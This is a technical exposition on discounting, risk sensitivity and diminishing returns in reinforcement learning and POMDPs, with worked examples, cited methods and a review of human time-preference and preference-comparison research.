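The comparison uses two sets of discount weights. The exponential weights are the usual γ^t, with γ = 0.8. The hyperbolic weights are 1/(1 + t), which fall faster at first and more slowly later. For each set, one agent maximises the expected discounted payoff, and two others apply exponential utility to the discounted payoff, with curvatures of 0.5 and 1.5. Each of the six agents has a different best target.

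| Target | Payoff | Step at which it arrives | Agent for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 1 | Hyperbolic, risk-neutral |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 3 | Exponential, risk-neutral |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 5 | Exponential, curvature 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 for certain | 7 | Exponential, curvature 1.5 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 9 | Hyperbolic, curvature 0.5 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 11 | Hyperbolic, curvature 1.5 |

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic weights moves the risk-neutral agent to a nearer target but moves both cautious agents to farther ones. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply over the first few steps, which favours the nearest gamble, and slowly after that, which makes it worthwhile for a cautious agent to continue to a safer payoff.

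A designer cannot reproduce this caution by adjusting γ. Target 2 gives an average reward of 35 at step 3. Targets 3, 4 and 6 give no more than that on average, and they give it later, so an agent that maximises the expected discounted sum never chooses them for any γ below 1. It chooses target 1 when γ is below about 0.76, target 2 when γ is between about 0.76 and 0.96, and target 5 when γ is higher.

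Moghimi and colleagues built the example to separate the six agents, and its cautious agents are extremely cautious. An agent with a curvature of 0.5 never values a gamble with a 50% chance of paying nothing at more than a guaranteed 1.39 discounted units, however large the other payoff. The example proves that delay and risk need separate treatment, but it doesn't show how often this matters in real problems.

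### Harms that come later

Discounting reduces the weight of later harms as well as later benefits. With γ = 0.9, avoiding one unit of harm now is worth accepting up to 194 units fifty steps later. If each step is a week, a drug that brings one unit of relief today and 100 units of organ damage in fifty weeks has a discounted return of 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. A doctor who maximizes discounted return would therefore prescribe it if the alternative has a return of zero.

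Diminishing returns imply the opposite pattern for repeated losses. Someone who loses a unit at every step has less each time, so each further loss lowers utility by more. Under the exponential utility used above, the first lost unit lowers utility by 1.11 and the tenth by 2.87. Ten losses lower it by 18.7 altogether, but the discounted sum of the losses is only 6.51. Matching a steady loss of one unit per step requires a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so no discount factor below 1 can represent it.

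Larger penalties don't reliably solve the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of −100 if it expects enough reward elsewhere. The book recommends recording harm separately from reward and setting a limit on it. But the standard version of this method discounts harm as well, so the limit can allow more harm if it happens later.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) shows how designers choose such a limit. Suppose they will tolerate dangerous actions in 10% of steps, and the discount factor for costs is 0.99. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly over time, their discounted total is about 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the designers set the limit at 10.

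The limit allows more dangerous actions if they come late. An agent that acts safely for 230 steps and then dangerously at every step has a discounted cost of 9.9, which is within the limit. Over 1,000 steps, it would act dangerously 770 times instead of the intended 100. An agent that acts dangerously in only the first eleven steps would exceed the limit. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping an undiscounted running total of the cost.

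### Plentiful and scarce goods

A discount factor also treats all goods alike at a given step, however much of each the recipient already has. Suppose an agent supplies a camp for twenty steps and can bring either 1.1 crates of food or 1 crate of water at each step, with the number of crates as its reward. In the last column, each good has its own exponential utility, 10(1 − 0.9^x) for x crates, and the two utilities are added.

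| Plan | Discounted return | Total utility of food and water |
|---|---|---|
| Bring food every time | 9.66 | 9.02 |
| Alternate, starting with food | 9.25 | 13.38 |

The discounted sum favours bringing only food. By the end, the camp would have 22 crates of food and no water. A first crate of water would then be worth about ten times as much as another crate of food.

Koenig and colleagues note that designers commonly combine several goals by giving each a fixed weight. In this example, the weights can only change which good the agent brings. The best plan is to bring only food if a crate of water has a weight below 1.1, and only water if the weight is above 1.1. At exactly 1.1, every mixture ties. Separate discount factors for the two goods don't solve the problem either, because they depend on the step and not on what the agent has already brought.

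### When the approximation is good enough

Discounting can approximate diminishing returns even when the flow of reward isn't perfectly steady. Suppose reward alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 units for ten steps. The total is ten units, with an exponential utility of 6.51. The discounted return is 6.34 if the smaller reward comes first and 6.68 if the larger does, so the error is less than 3%. Discounting is a reasonable substitute for diminishing returns when the plans differ mainly in how long such a flow lasts and γ suits its average rate.

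Ignoring risk causes a small error when the stakes are small. With the exponential utility above, the coin toss for twenty units or nothing is worth 4.5 units less than its average. A toss for two units or nothing is worth only 0.05 units less than its average, because this gap shrinks roughly with the square of the stakes.

Moghimi and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that applies exponential utility to its discounted return. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the curvature is 0.105, the agent loses at most 0.02 units by ignoring risk after step 20. This bound does not show that the loss is small for someone who gives later outcomes full weight.

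The household battery program meets these conditions well because it earns small amounts of a single good. The doctor's decision about surgery meets them much less well, since one operation can determine most of the patient's future health and may cause harm that appears years later.

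## How can diminishing returns be modelled directly?

When discounting is a poor substitute for diminishing returns, as in the doctor's decision about surgery, a modeller can put a concave utility function into the objective instead. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how much the agent has to remember.

### A concave function of each step's amount

The simplest method is to apply the utility function to the amount the agent receives in each step and use the result as the reward. If the utility of x units is √x, a step that brings 16 units has a reward of 4. For each state and action, the modeller averages √x over the possible amounts and uses the average as R(s, a). Every ordinary POMDP method still works.

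When the amount is uncertain, the modeller has to average the square roots of the possible amounts rather than take the square root of the average amount. If a step brings 16 units or nothing with equal probability, the average square root is 2. The square root of the average amount is 2.83, and using that as the reward would make the gamble worth the same as 8 certain units.

This method corrects for excess within a step but not across steps. That is reasonable for a good that is used up straight away, such as a meal, because last week's dinner doesn't make tonight's less valuable. It is wrong for savings, because the money from earlier steps is still there.

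The result also depends on the length of a step. Suppose one plan delivers seven units on Monday and another delivers one unit each day that week. With daily steps, the first plan scores 2.65 and the second scores 7. With weekly steps, both score 2.65. A step should therefore last about as long as the good does.

### A concave function of the total

If earlier amounts still matter, the function has to apply to the total. Suppose a trader has two market days, and her utility is the square root of the total number of coins she earns. On the first day she can take a safe pitch that earns 7 coins, or a risky one that earns 16 or nothing with equal probability. On the second day the safe pitch earns 4 coins, and the risky one earns 12 or nothing.

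Planning starts with the second day and considers every total she might have by then.

| Coins after the first day | Expected utility of the safe pitch | Expected utility of the risky pitch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2 | ½√0 + ½√12 = 1.73 | Safe |
| 7 | √11 = 3.32 | ½√7 + ½√19 = 3.50 | Risky |
| 16 | √20 = 4.47 | ½√16 + ½√28 = 4.65 | Risky |

The safe pitch is better only if she has less than half a coin. On the first day, the risky pitch leads to the first or last row with equal probability, so it is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4.65 = 3.32. The safe pitch leads to the middle row and is worth 3.50. She should therefore choose the safe pitch on the first day and the risky pitch on the second.

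This is ordinary backward planning over an accumulated-reward state, which combines the usual state with the running total. The agent gets no reward until the end, when it receives the utility of the total. The extra memory is only one number, but the planner needs a decision for every value it can take. In the doctor's case, weekly rewards are whole numbers from −4 to 6, so after a year the total could take up to 521 values. With four states, there are up to 2,084 combinations of state and total.

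### Expected utility of a total, or utility of an expected total

The trader maximises E[√total]. If she maximised √E[total] instead, she would take the risky pitch on both days, because that gives the highest average total, 14 coins. The square root always rises with its input, so taking it after averaging leads to the same choices as maximising the average total itself.

With several goods, applying the curve after averaging does affect choices, but it can fail to account for risk. Suppose the camp that needs food and water has an exponential utility of 10(1 − 0.9^x) for x crates of each good. One plan brings ten crates of each. Another tosses a coin and brings either twenty crates of food or twenty of water. Both plans bring ten crates of each on average, so the utility of the expected totals is 13.03 for both. But the expected utility of the totals is 13.03 for the first plan and only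 8.78 for the second, because the coin toss always leaves the camp without one of the goods. The utility of the expected totals would suit a supplier with hundreds of camps that can share their crates, but not a single camp.

### Discounting the running total

If the agent also discounts, it has to know how much the next reward counts beside the rewards it already has. The accumulated-reward method of Moghimi and colleagues handles this by restating past reward in present terms. After each reward r, the agent updates a stock C to

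(C + r)/γ.

With γ = 0.9 and an initial stock of zero, rewards of 3 and then 2 give a stock of 3.33 and then 5.93. The stock grows even when no reward arrives, because future rewards count for less relative to it. At step t, the discounted return of the whole process is γ^t(C + G), where C is the stock and G is the discounted return from that step on.

For each state, stock and time step, the agent needs the whole probability distribution of G under each action, because the expected value of a curved function can't be calculated from the mean alone. It adds the stock to each possible G, multiplies by γ^t, applies the utility function, and picks the action with the highest average utility. The calculation starts at the last step, where G is zero, and works backwards. Moghimi and colleagues prove that this gives an optimal policy for a known, finite horizon. It also works with other discount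 weights if the ratio of each step's weight to the previous step's replaces γ in the update.

In an investment problem used to test the method, an agent could buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another for 150 at the end. As expected with a concave utility, the risk-averse agent chose more conservative portfolios and usually bought only one goal, so its expected reward was lower.

A larger test compared two agents with the same hyperbolic discount weights on 50 Atari video games. One followed a plan made from the start of the game, with a policy that could change over time. The other, based on earlier work, treated every step as a new start. The first agent did better in 39 of the 50 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%, over three training runs per game. It also did considerably better than an agent that knew the time but still treated each step as a new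 start. The test supports planning consistently when the discount rate changes, but it gives no evidence about diminishing returns because the agents' utility curves did not differ.

An agent with exponential utility becomes almost indifferent to risk late in a discounted process. Moghimi and colleagues prove that the same happens with other smooth, increasing utility curves if the rewards are bounded. At step 30, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 adds only 0.085 to the discounted return. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the agent chooses almost entirely by expected return.

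For exponential utility, the bound on the loss from ignoring late risks depends on the square of the total discount weight of the remaining steps. At γ = 0.9, waiting ten more steps before ignoring risk cuts the bound to about an eighth. A doctor whose patient is as cautious about later weeks as about earlier ones therefore needs a γ much closer to 1.

If utility instead rises until total reward reaches 10 and then stays flat, an agent that has passed 10 becomes indifferent to all further reward, including its average.

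### When the agent cannot see its rewards

Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that what an agent in a POMDP has to remember depends on whether it knows its past rewards. If the reward doesn't depend on the hidden state, the agent can add up its past rewards exactly, and needs only its usual belief, the running total and, with discounting, the time step. If the reward depends on the hidden state and the agent can't see the reward, the total is uncertain, and the agent needs a joint probability distribution over states and totals.

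Separate distributions over the state and the total aren't enough, because the two are correlated. Suppose a patient has been either mildly or seriously ill for four weeks, with equal probability, and the doctor can't tell which. A week is worth 3 if the illness is mild and 1 if it is serious, so the total so far is 12 or 4. Drug A would add 5 to the total if the illness is mild, and drug B would add 4 if it is serious. Neither would help otherwise.

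| How the doctor evaluates the drugs | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra reward | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Expected √total, treating state and total as independent | 3.15 | 3.07 |
| Expected √total, using the joint distribution | 3.06 | 3.15 |

Only the joint distribution gives the right answer, drug B. Drug B helps when the patient's total so far is lower, so the units it adds are worth more. Treating the state and the total as independent assigns a probability of one quarter to a mildly ill patient with a total of 4, a combination that cannot occur.

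The joint update is an ordinary belief update over pairs of a state and a total, except that the agent also adds each state's reward to the total paired with that state. Bäuerle and Rieder apply this to a seller who receives offers for a house from an unknown distribution and pays an unseen cost for every offer she turns down. Her best policy is to accept any offer above a threshold that depends on what she has learned.

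Exponential utility makes the joint distribution unnecessary. The agent can keep one probability per state, as long as each update also weights the states by the reward earned there:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) e^(−aR(s, a)) b(s).

The sum is over the previous states s, and the coefficient a in the exponent is the curvature, not the action. In the example, with a curvature of 0.105, the weights for mild and serious illness are 0.5 × 0.9¹² and 0.5 × 0.9⁴. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives serious illness a weight of 0.70. The doctor still thinks the two are equally likely, but she plans as if serious illness had that probability, because extra units are worth more to a patient who has had fewer. If she had seen the past rewards, the same factor would apply to every remaining state and would cancel out. With discounting, the curvature in the formula must be multiplied by γ at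 each step.

*Multivariate Utility Optimization* (Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer, 2018) extends this to utility functions that are sums of exponentials, for problems with a finite horizon and finitely many states. The agent keeps a separate set of weights over the states for each exponential, because each exponential weights past reward differently. With four states and three exponentials, the agent tracks 12 numbers, while a joint distribution over the doctor's states and totals could need 2,084.

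Many other curves can be approximated this way. The square root, for example, is a weighted mixture of exponential utilities with different curvatures. If the approximation stays within ε of the intended curve for every possible total, the best policy for the approximation loses at most 2ε in expected utility under the intended curve.

### Planning with risk and a hidden state

*Risk-Sensitive Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Marecki and Varakantham, 2010) gives an exact method for finite horizons that allows any non-decreasing, piecewise linear utility function. Such a function can approximate any smooth concave curve. The method, functional value iteration, works like the exact algorithms for ordinary POMDPs, except that each conditional plan has a function for each state instead of a single expected value. The function gives the plan's expected utility for every possible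 running total of reward.

Later papers disagree about whether this method assumes that the agent sees its costs. Laschos and colleagues say it does, but *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* (Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, 2016) describes it as a method for unseen costs. The 2016 account is probably more reliable, since Varakantham also co-wrote the paper that introduced the method.

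Hou and colleagues extended the method to both cases and compared it with a search through the beliefs the agent could reach. The agent tried to reach a goal without exceeding a fixed budget. On 50 random problems with 100 states, the search solved every problem within the ten-minute limit, while functional value iteration solved at most 10% of them. When the agent could see its costs, its average probability of success rose from 0.205 to 0.214, because the costs were also evidence about the hidden state. The search then took 8.7 seconds on average instead of 3.9, because there were more signals to plan for.

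A point-based version with 1,000 beliefs also reached 0.205 when costs were unseen. With fewer beliefs, it sometimes found no useful policy for a taxi driver or a navigating agent. These experiments test methods for tracking a total, but not diminishing returns, because the utility is 1 for reaching the goal within the budget and 0 otherwise. With this utility, the agent may take large risks when only a lucky outcome would keep it within budget.

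### Rewards that shrink with each visit

Sometimes the diminishing returns come from a particular source, such as a bush with fewer berries each time someone picks from it. Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023), in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, give the reward for visiting state s at time t as

r_λ(s, t) = λ(s)^n(s,t) × r(s),

where r(s) is the reward for the first visit, n(s, t) is the number of earlier visits, and λ(s) lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a bush that gives 10 at first gives 5 on the second visit and 2.5 on the third. Before discounting, the total from one source follows the same curve as exponential utility, but with visits in place of units.

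Suppose a picker can choose between two bushes, which first give 10 and 6, and switching takes no extra time. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Bushes that never run down (λ = 1) | Bushes that halve at each visit (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the better bush | 100 | 18.2 |
| Alternate, starting at the better bush | 81.1 | 25.9 |

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that no Bellman equation can give these values using only the immediate reward and the value of the next state. The next state's value counts any return to the present bush as a first visit, when it should be worth only λ times as much. The correct equation is

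V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)] − γ(1 − λ) r(s) E[Φ(s′, s)].

Here Φ(s′, s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s by an agent that starts from s′, with each repeat visit counting λ times as much as the one before. The λ representation is the table of these numbers for every pair of states. For the alternating policy, Φ from the second bush to the first is 1.51. The last term therefore subtracts 6.8 from the uncorrected value of 32.7, which gives 25.9.

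The λ representation has its own Bellman equation, so an agent can compute it by the usual repeated updates. With λ = 1, it counts every visit in full, and with λ = 0, it counts only the first. For a process with 100 states, it is a table of 10,000 entries instead of 100 values, but the same table can evaluate the policy for any first-visit rewards, as long as λ stays the same.

In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms with three sources of reward, all with λ = 0.5. It already had four policies, each for reaching a reward in a different room, and used the λ representation to choose among them. Over 50 episodes, an agent that assumed the correct λ earned more on average than agents that assumed 0 or 1. The agent stayed too long at a source when the assumed value was too high and left too early when it was too low. The correct value also did best when the agent saw only first-person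 images and used the last seven frames as memory.

In a further experiment, the agent learned λ from how quickly rewards fell, which improved its performance. Another environment had one large source on one side and many small ones on the other. An agent with λ = 1 went to the large source and stayed there. An agent with λ = 0.1 spent a few steps at each source and moved on, much as foraging theory predicts for animals.

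In all these environments rewards shrink exactly as the formula requires, so the results show that the representation works when λ is right, but not that real rewards shrink by a constant factor. The representation also covers only future rewards, so an agent that has already visited a source must separately remember how much is left. If the agent isn't sure where it has been, that memory is uncertain too. The rewards also have to reset at the start of each episode, because the formula doesn't allow the berries to grow back.

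### Separating attitudes to time and risk

Applying a single curve to each step's amount determines both the attitude to uneven income over time and the attitude to gambles. With √x and no discounting, 16 units followed by nothing are as good as 4 units in each of two steps, and a coin toss for 16 units or nothing is as good as 4 units for certain. But someone may dislike gambles and not mind an uneven income. Recursive utility uses a separate function for each attitude.

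It defines the value of a plan as V = W(c, m), where c is what the agent receives now and m is the certain future value it considers as good as its uncertain future. Koopmans introduced the function W for futures without chance, and W = u(c) + γm gives ordinary discounting. Kreps and Porteus extended the approach to gambles in 1978. In 1989 Epstein and Zin gave a widely used version:

V_t = [(1 − γ)c_t^ρ + γm_t^ρ]^(1/ρ), with m_t = (E[V_(t+1)^α])^(1/α).

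A lower ρ means a stronger dislike of uneven amounts over time, and a lower α means a stronger dislike of gambles. If ρ and α are equal and positive, the formula ranks plans by the expected discounted sum of c^ρ.

When ρ and α differ, the agent also cares about when it learns an outcome. Take ρ = 1, α = ½ and γ = 0.9, and divide every value by 1 − γ, so that V = c + 0.9m. The agent will receive 20 units at step 1, and a coin toss will decide whether it receives 100 or nothing at step 2. If it learns the result at step 1, its value then is 110 or 20, and its value at step 0 is 50.4. If it learns the result only at step 2, its value at step 0 is 38.3. The agent would give up some reward to learn early even though it can't act on the information. If α were greater than ρ, it could prefer to learn late, so the guarantee that free information never hurts would no longer hold.

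Planning still works backwards with one extra calculation, the certain equivalent m. Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2020), in *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*, study a related recursion, in which a function δ discounts the next value before the agent averages:

V = u + E[δ(V′)].

Under these conditions, an agent that sees the state can act optimally by using the same rule at every step. If the agent instead applies δ repeatedly along each course of events and averages only at the end, the optimal policies in earlier work depend on the history.

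The function δ can treat gains and losses differently. Suppose it multiplies positive future values by 0.9 and negative ones by 0.99. The drug that brings one unit of relief now and 100 units of damage in fifty weeks then has a value of −59.5, compared with 0.48 under ordinary discounting. But δ applies to the total future value, so if other rewards keep that total positive at every step, the damage is still multiplied by 0.9 at each step.

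When the state is hidden, a planner can apply a recursive utility to beliefs, but m then reflects only risks that will show up in the agent's later beliefs. If the doctor never learns how good a week was, she values it at its average reward, however much that reward might have varied. Someone who cares about this variation needs the joint distribution again.

Some preferences change with experience, as when a person gets used to a high income. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) asks how little of the past an agent with such preferences has to remember. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any shared next step. For the patient who judges an illness by its worst week, the memory could be just the worst week so far.

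Haskell proves that no smaller memory would support a recursive calculation of the same preferences, and gives conditions for splitting the memory into one part for beliefs and another for tastes. The theory covers finite horizons and physical states that the agent sees. It can identify the memory a set of preferences needs, but some preferences need the whole history.

### What each method costs

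The table compares the methods for an agent in a POMDP. A policy is stationary if it uses the same rule at every step to choose an action based on what the agent tracks.

| Method | What the agent tracks | Can the best policy be stationary? |
|---|---|---|
| Concave function of each step's amount | Belief | Yes, with an infinite horizon and discounting |
| Concave function of the total, rewards seen | Belief and running total | Not in general with discounting or a fixed horizon |
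| Concave function of the total, rewards unseen | Joint distribution of state and total | Not in general with discounting or a fixed horizon |
| Exponential utility of the total, rewards unseen | Reweighted belief | Not in general with discounting or a fixed horizon |
| Rewards that shrink with visits | Belief and past visits, jointly if visits are uncertain | Yes, if the agent tracks the visits |
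| Recursive utility defined on beliefs | Belief | Yes, under suitable conditions |

An agent that learns from experience also needs more data if it has extra memory. Suppose a process has 100 states and 4 actions, and the agent rounds its running total to 50 levels. If it treats each combination of state and total as unrelated, it must learn about 20,000 state-action pairs, which takes 2 million trials at 100 trials per pair.

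Most of this is unnecessary, because the total doesn't affect how the world changes. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) learn the world and the memory separately, and reuse what the agent learns about the world at every level of memory. In the example, the agent would need 40,000 trials to learn about the world. If the change in the total depends only on its present level and the state reached, the agent would also need one observation of each of the 5,000 combinations of the two. An agent that already knows how to add up its rewards doesn't need those 5,000 observations.

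Trapasso and colleagues tested the method on five maps, each with seven tasks whose rewards depended on the history. It needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much experience as standard methods. The tasks involved completing goals in order, not diminishing returns, but the reduction in experience comes from the same separation. But the method requires the agent to see both the state and its memory, so a doctor who can see neither her patient's condition nor how much good the treatment has done so far couldn't use it directly.

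## Does a discounted sum describe what a person values over time?

Even an objective with diminishing returns can misdescribe what a person values, because people may not value their lives as sums over time steps. Paul Samuelson, the economist who introduced the discounted sum as a model of choice in 1937, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and denied that his formula had any connection with welfare.

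According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, economists adopted Samuelson's discounted sum because it was simple and looked like compound interest, not because experiments supported it. Earlier writers had used several factors to explain how patient people are. In 1834 John Rae listed the wish to provide for others, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and the appeal of immediate pleasures. Samuelson's formula combined these into a single discount rate. Researchers have since tested almost every assumption behind the formula, and Frederick and colleagues conclude that each fails in at least some situations.

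### Changing one's mind as the date approaches

With a constant γ, adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which is better. In 1995 Kirby and Herrnstein tested this by offering 36 people choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. As the delays to both rewards shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller.

A survey that Thaler published in 1981 shows the same pattern. He asked people how much money they would need later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. The equivalent constant yearly discount factors are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.83, so people discounted the first month far more steeply than the later years.

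Psychologists usually fit such answers with a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward of A after a delay of D days has a present value of

A/(1 + kD).

Suppose k is 0.013, about the human figure that *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison. Someone can choose between $100 on a given date and $130 thirty days later.

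| Days until the $100 | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $130 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56.2 | 59.9 | Wait for $130 |
| 23 | 77.0 | 77.0 | Nearly a tie |
| 0 | 100 | 93.5 | Take $100 |

Until about 23 days before the first payment, she intends to wait for the later one. Then she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Someone with a constant daily γ above about 0.9913 would wait in every row, and someone with a lower γ would take the $100 in every row.

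The economist Robert Strotz described this conflict between present and later plans in the 1950s. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes David Laibson's simpler version, which keeps γ constant but multiplies every reward after the present step by an extra factor β. Suppose β is 0.7 and γ is 1, and a physiotherapy session gives a patient a reward of −6 on the day and 8 the day after. The day before the session, she values it at 0.7 × (−6 + 8) = 1.4 and plans to go. On the day, she values it at −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 and stays at home. If she faces the same choice every morning, she may put it off indefinitely.

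### Larger sums, losses and delays

People also discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. In another version of Thaler's survey, people were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 now and $350 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, which implies yearly discount factors of 0.25, 0.71 and 0.75.

People discount gains more than losses. Frederick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were indifferent between gaining $10 now and $21 in a year, and between losing $10 now and $15 in a year, which implies yearly discount factors of 0.48 for gains and 0.67 for losses. Discounting also depends on whether a change in timing is framed as a delay or a speed-up. People who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it at once, while people who expected it at once wanted $126 to wait a year.

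These patterns appear in many countries. Ruggeri, Pascu, Rutherford and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries, using local currencies. A typical question was whether people would rather have $500 today or $550 in 12 months (Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*). The researchers looked for five departures from constant discounting, including a bias towards the present and the effects of size, sign and framing, and found them at similar rates across the sample. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others. However, extreme or inconsistent choices were associated with inequality, high inflation and worse financial conditions generally.

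The link with inflation is a reason for caution about what these experiments measure. When prices are rising, money buys less later, so someone who takes it now may not be impatient. She also doesn't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives. In Samuelson's model, someone who can give up $5,000 today for $10,000 in five years should work out her best spending plan with and without the offer, then compare the two. If she can borrow and save freely, the market interest rate should determine her choice, whatever her own γ. People probably don't do this calculation, so some of the anomalies may come from judging each offer in isolation. Defending the model this way means accepting that it doesn't describe how people choose.

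### Judging a whole sequence

A discounted sum with γ below 1 favours getting the best things first. If a French dinner is worth F and a Greek one G, eating the French dinner first raises the sum by (1 − γ)(F − G), which is positive for anyone who prefers French food.

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), Loewenstein and Prelec asked students to choose between dinners at a French and a Greek restaurant, and when to have them. Among those who preferred the French restaurant, 80% wanted to go in one month rather than two. But when the plan also included a Greek dinner in the other month, 57% put the Greek dinner first. Once they saw the two dinners as a sequence, many wanted it to improve. They may have enjoyed looking forward to the better meal, or expected the Greek one to disappoint if it came second. A discounted sum that gives each meal a fixed reward can't represent either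 consideration.

A preference for a good ending can even lead people to choose more pain. In 1993 Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more, while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When offered a choice of which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

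If cold water always has a negative reward, no positive γ makes that choice right, because the longer trial contains all the discomfort of the shorter one and then adds more. Suppose the discomfort is 8 in each of the first six ten-second periods, then 7, 6 and 5 in the longer trial's last three. The undiscounted totals are 48 for the short trial and 66 for the long one. Kahneman and colleagues explained the choice by arguing that people's memory of pain depends heavily on its worst and last moments and very little on its duration. The average discomfort of those two moments is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so people would remember the long trial as less painful.

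A modeller can reproduce this preference by storing the worst moment so far in the state and giving the whole reward at the end. It is less clear whether a doctor should use such a reward. It would give the doctor a reason to prolong a painful procedure with a few minutes of milder pain, which improves the patient's memory of the procedure but adds to the pain. If what matters is how the patient feels at the time, the ordinary sum serves the patient better than the patient's own later choice would.

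### What people compare when they compare behaviour

Designers who train an agent on human comparisons usually assume that people tend to prefer the behaviour with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it doesn't include the crash, while the second includes the scrape. Most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

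Knox and colleagues propose that people go by regret, meaning how much value the behaviour gave up compared with acting as well as possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the best value attainable from a state. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. The first clip starts with the car safe (V\* = 0) and ends with a crash unavoidable (V\* = −100), so its regret is 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best that can happen (V\* = −5) and ends in safety, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

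To test the idea, they taught people a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, and lost $50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for each move. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward.

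The gain is modest, but the test was not biased towards regret. The best route was often hard to see, and the researchers had collected part of the data to help the summed-reward model learn. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

The result is consistent with people valuing sums of rewards. V\* is itself an expected sum, so a person who judges a clip by regret may hold exactly the values that the standard objective assumes and simply include what would happen after the clip.

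Whether a person chooses by total reward or by regret matters because a learner that assumes the wrong one may infer the wrong goal. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until a robot reaches a door. If people choose between clips of equal length by total reward, their choices would be the same with a reward of +1 per step, since adding 2 to every step raises both totals equally. But a robot trained on +1 per step would avoid the door forever. Choices based on regret can rule out the +1 reward, because it changes which actions are best.

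The total reward for a one-step clip also doesn't depend on γ, because its only reward has weight γ⁰ = 1. Comparisons of such clips therefore provide no information about how people discount. Knox and colleagues point out that well-known methods for training language models on human preferences treat each response as a single step. The designer therefore chooses the discount factor used with such a reward, rather than inferring it from people's comparisons.

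In the paper's own learning experiments, programs based on the regret assumption reached near-best performance more often than the other kind when there were few human preferences to learn from. With more preferences, both kinds reached near-best performance, and those based on regret usually still earned slightly more reward.

Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes people know the best course. *Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants an agent to reach a treasure. She wrongly believes that an agent leaving the grid on the left comes back on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which the agent moves left. A learner that knows the true map and assumes her preferences are based on regret will conclude that she likes the left edge.

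Marklund and Van Roy's alternative scores a clip by its summed reward plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. The learner fits the reward and the estimate separately, so it can attribute her choice to a mistaken belief instead of an odd desire. They prove that, under their assumptions, the reward recovered this way ranks complete futures as she does, even if her estimates are wrong. One of those assumptions is that some reward function represents her preferences over endless futures, so the proof can't establish whether a sum of rewards describes what she values.

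### Promises, variety and balance

Some ordinary values depend on more than the present step. Suppose a patient promised her daughter she would attend a wedding in week 3. Staying at home that week carries no penalty if she made no promise and a penalty of 10 if she did. The reward is therefore not Markov in the ordinary state, but adding one entry to the state for her outstanding promises makes it Markov. She knows what she promised, so the entry adds little difficulty in a POMDP, unless she has to guess whether her daughter would release her from the promise.

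The repaired model still treats promises in ways she might reject. With γ at 0.9 per week, the penalty for breaking a promise fifty weeks after making it is multiplied by only about 0.005 when she decides whether to make it, so the model would have her make such promises lightly. It would also have her break one promise now, at a penalty of 10, to avoid breaking two next week, at a discounted penalty of 18. If no other benefit could make her accept even the smallest extra risk of breaking her word, her preferences violate continuity, and representing them would require rewards ranked in order of priority, not a larger state.

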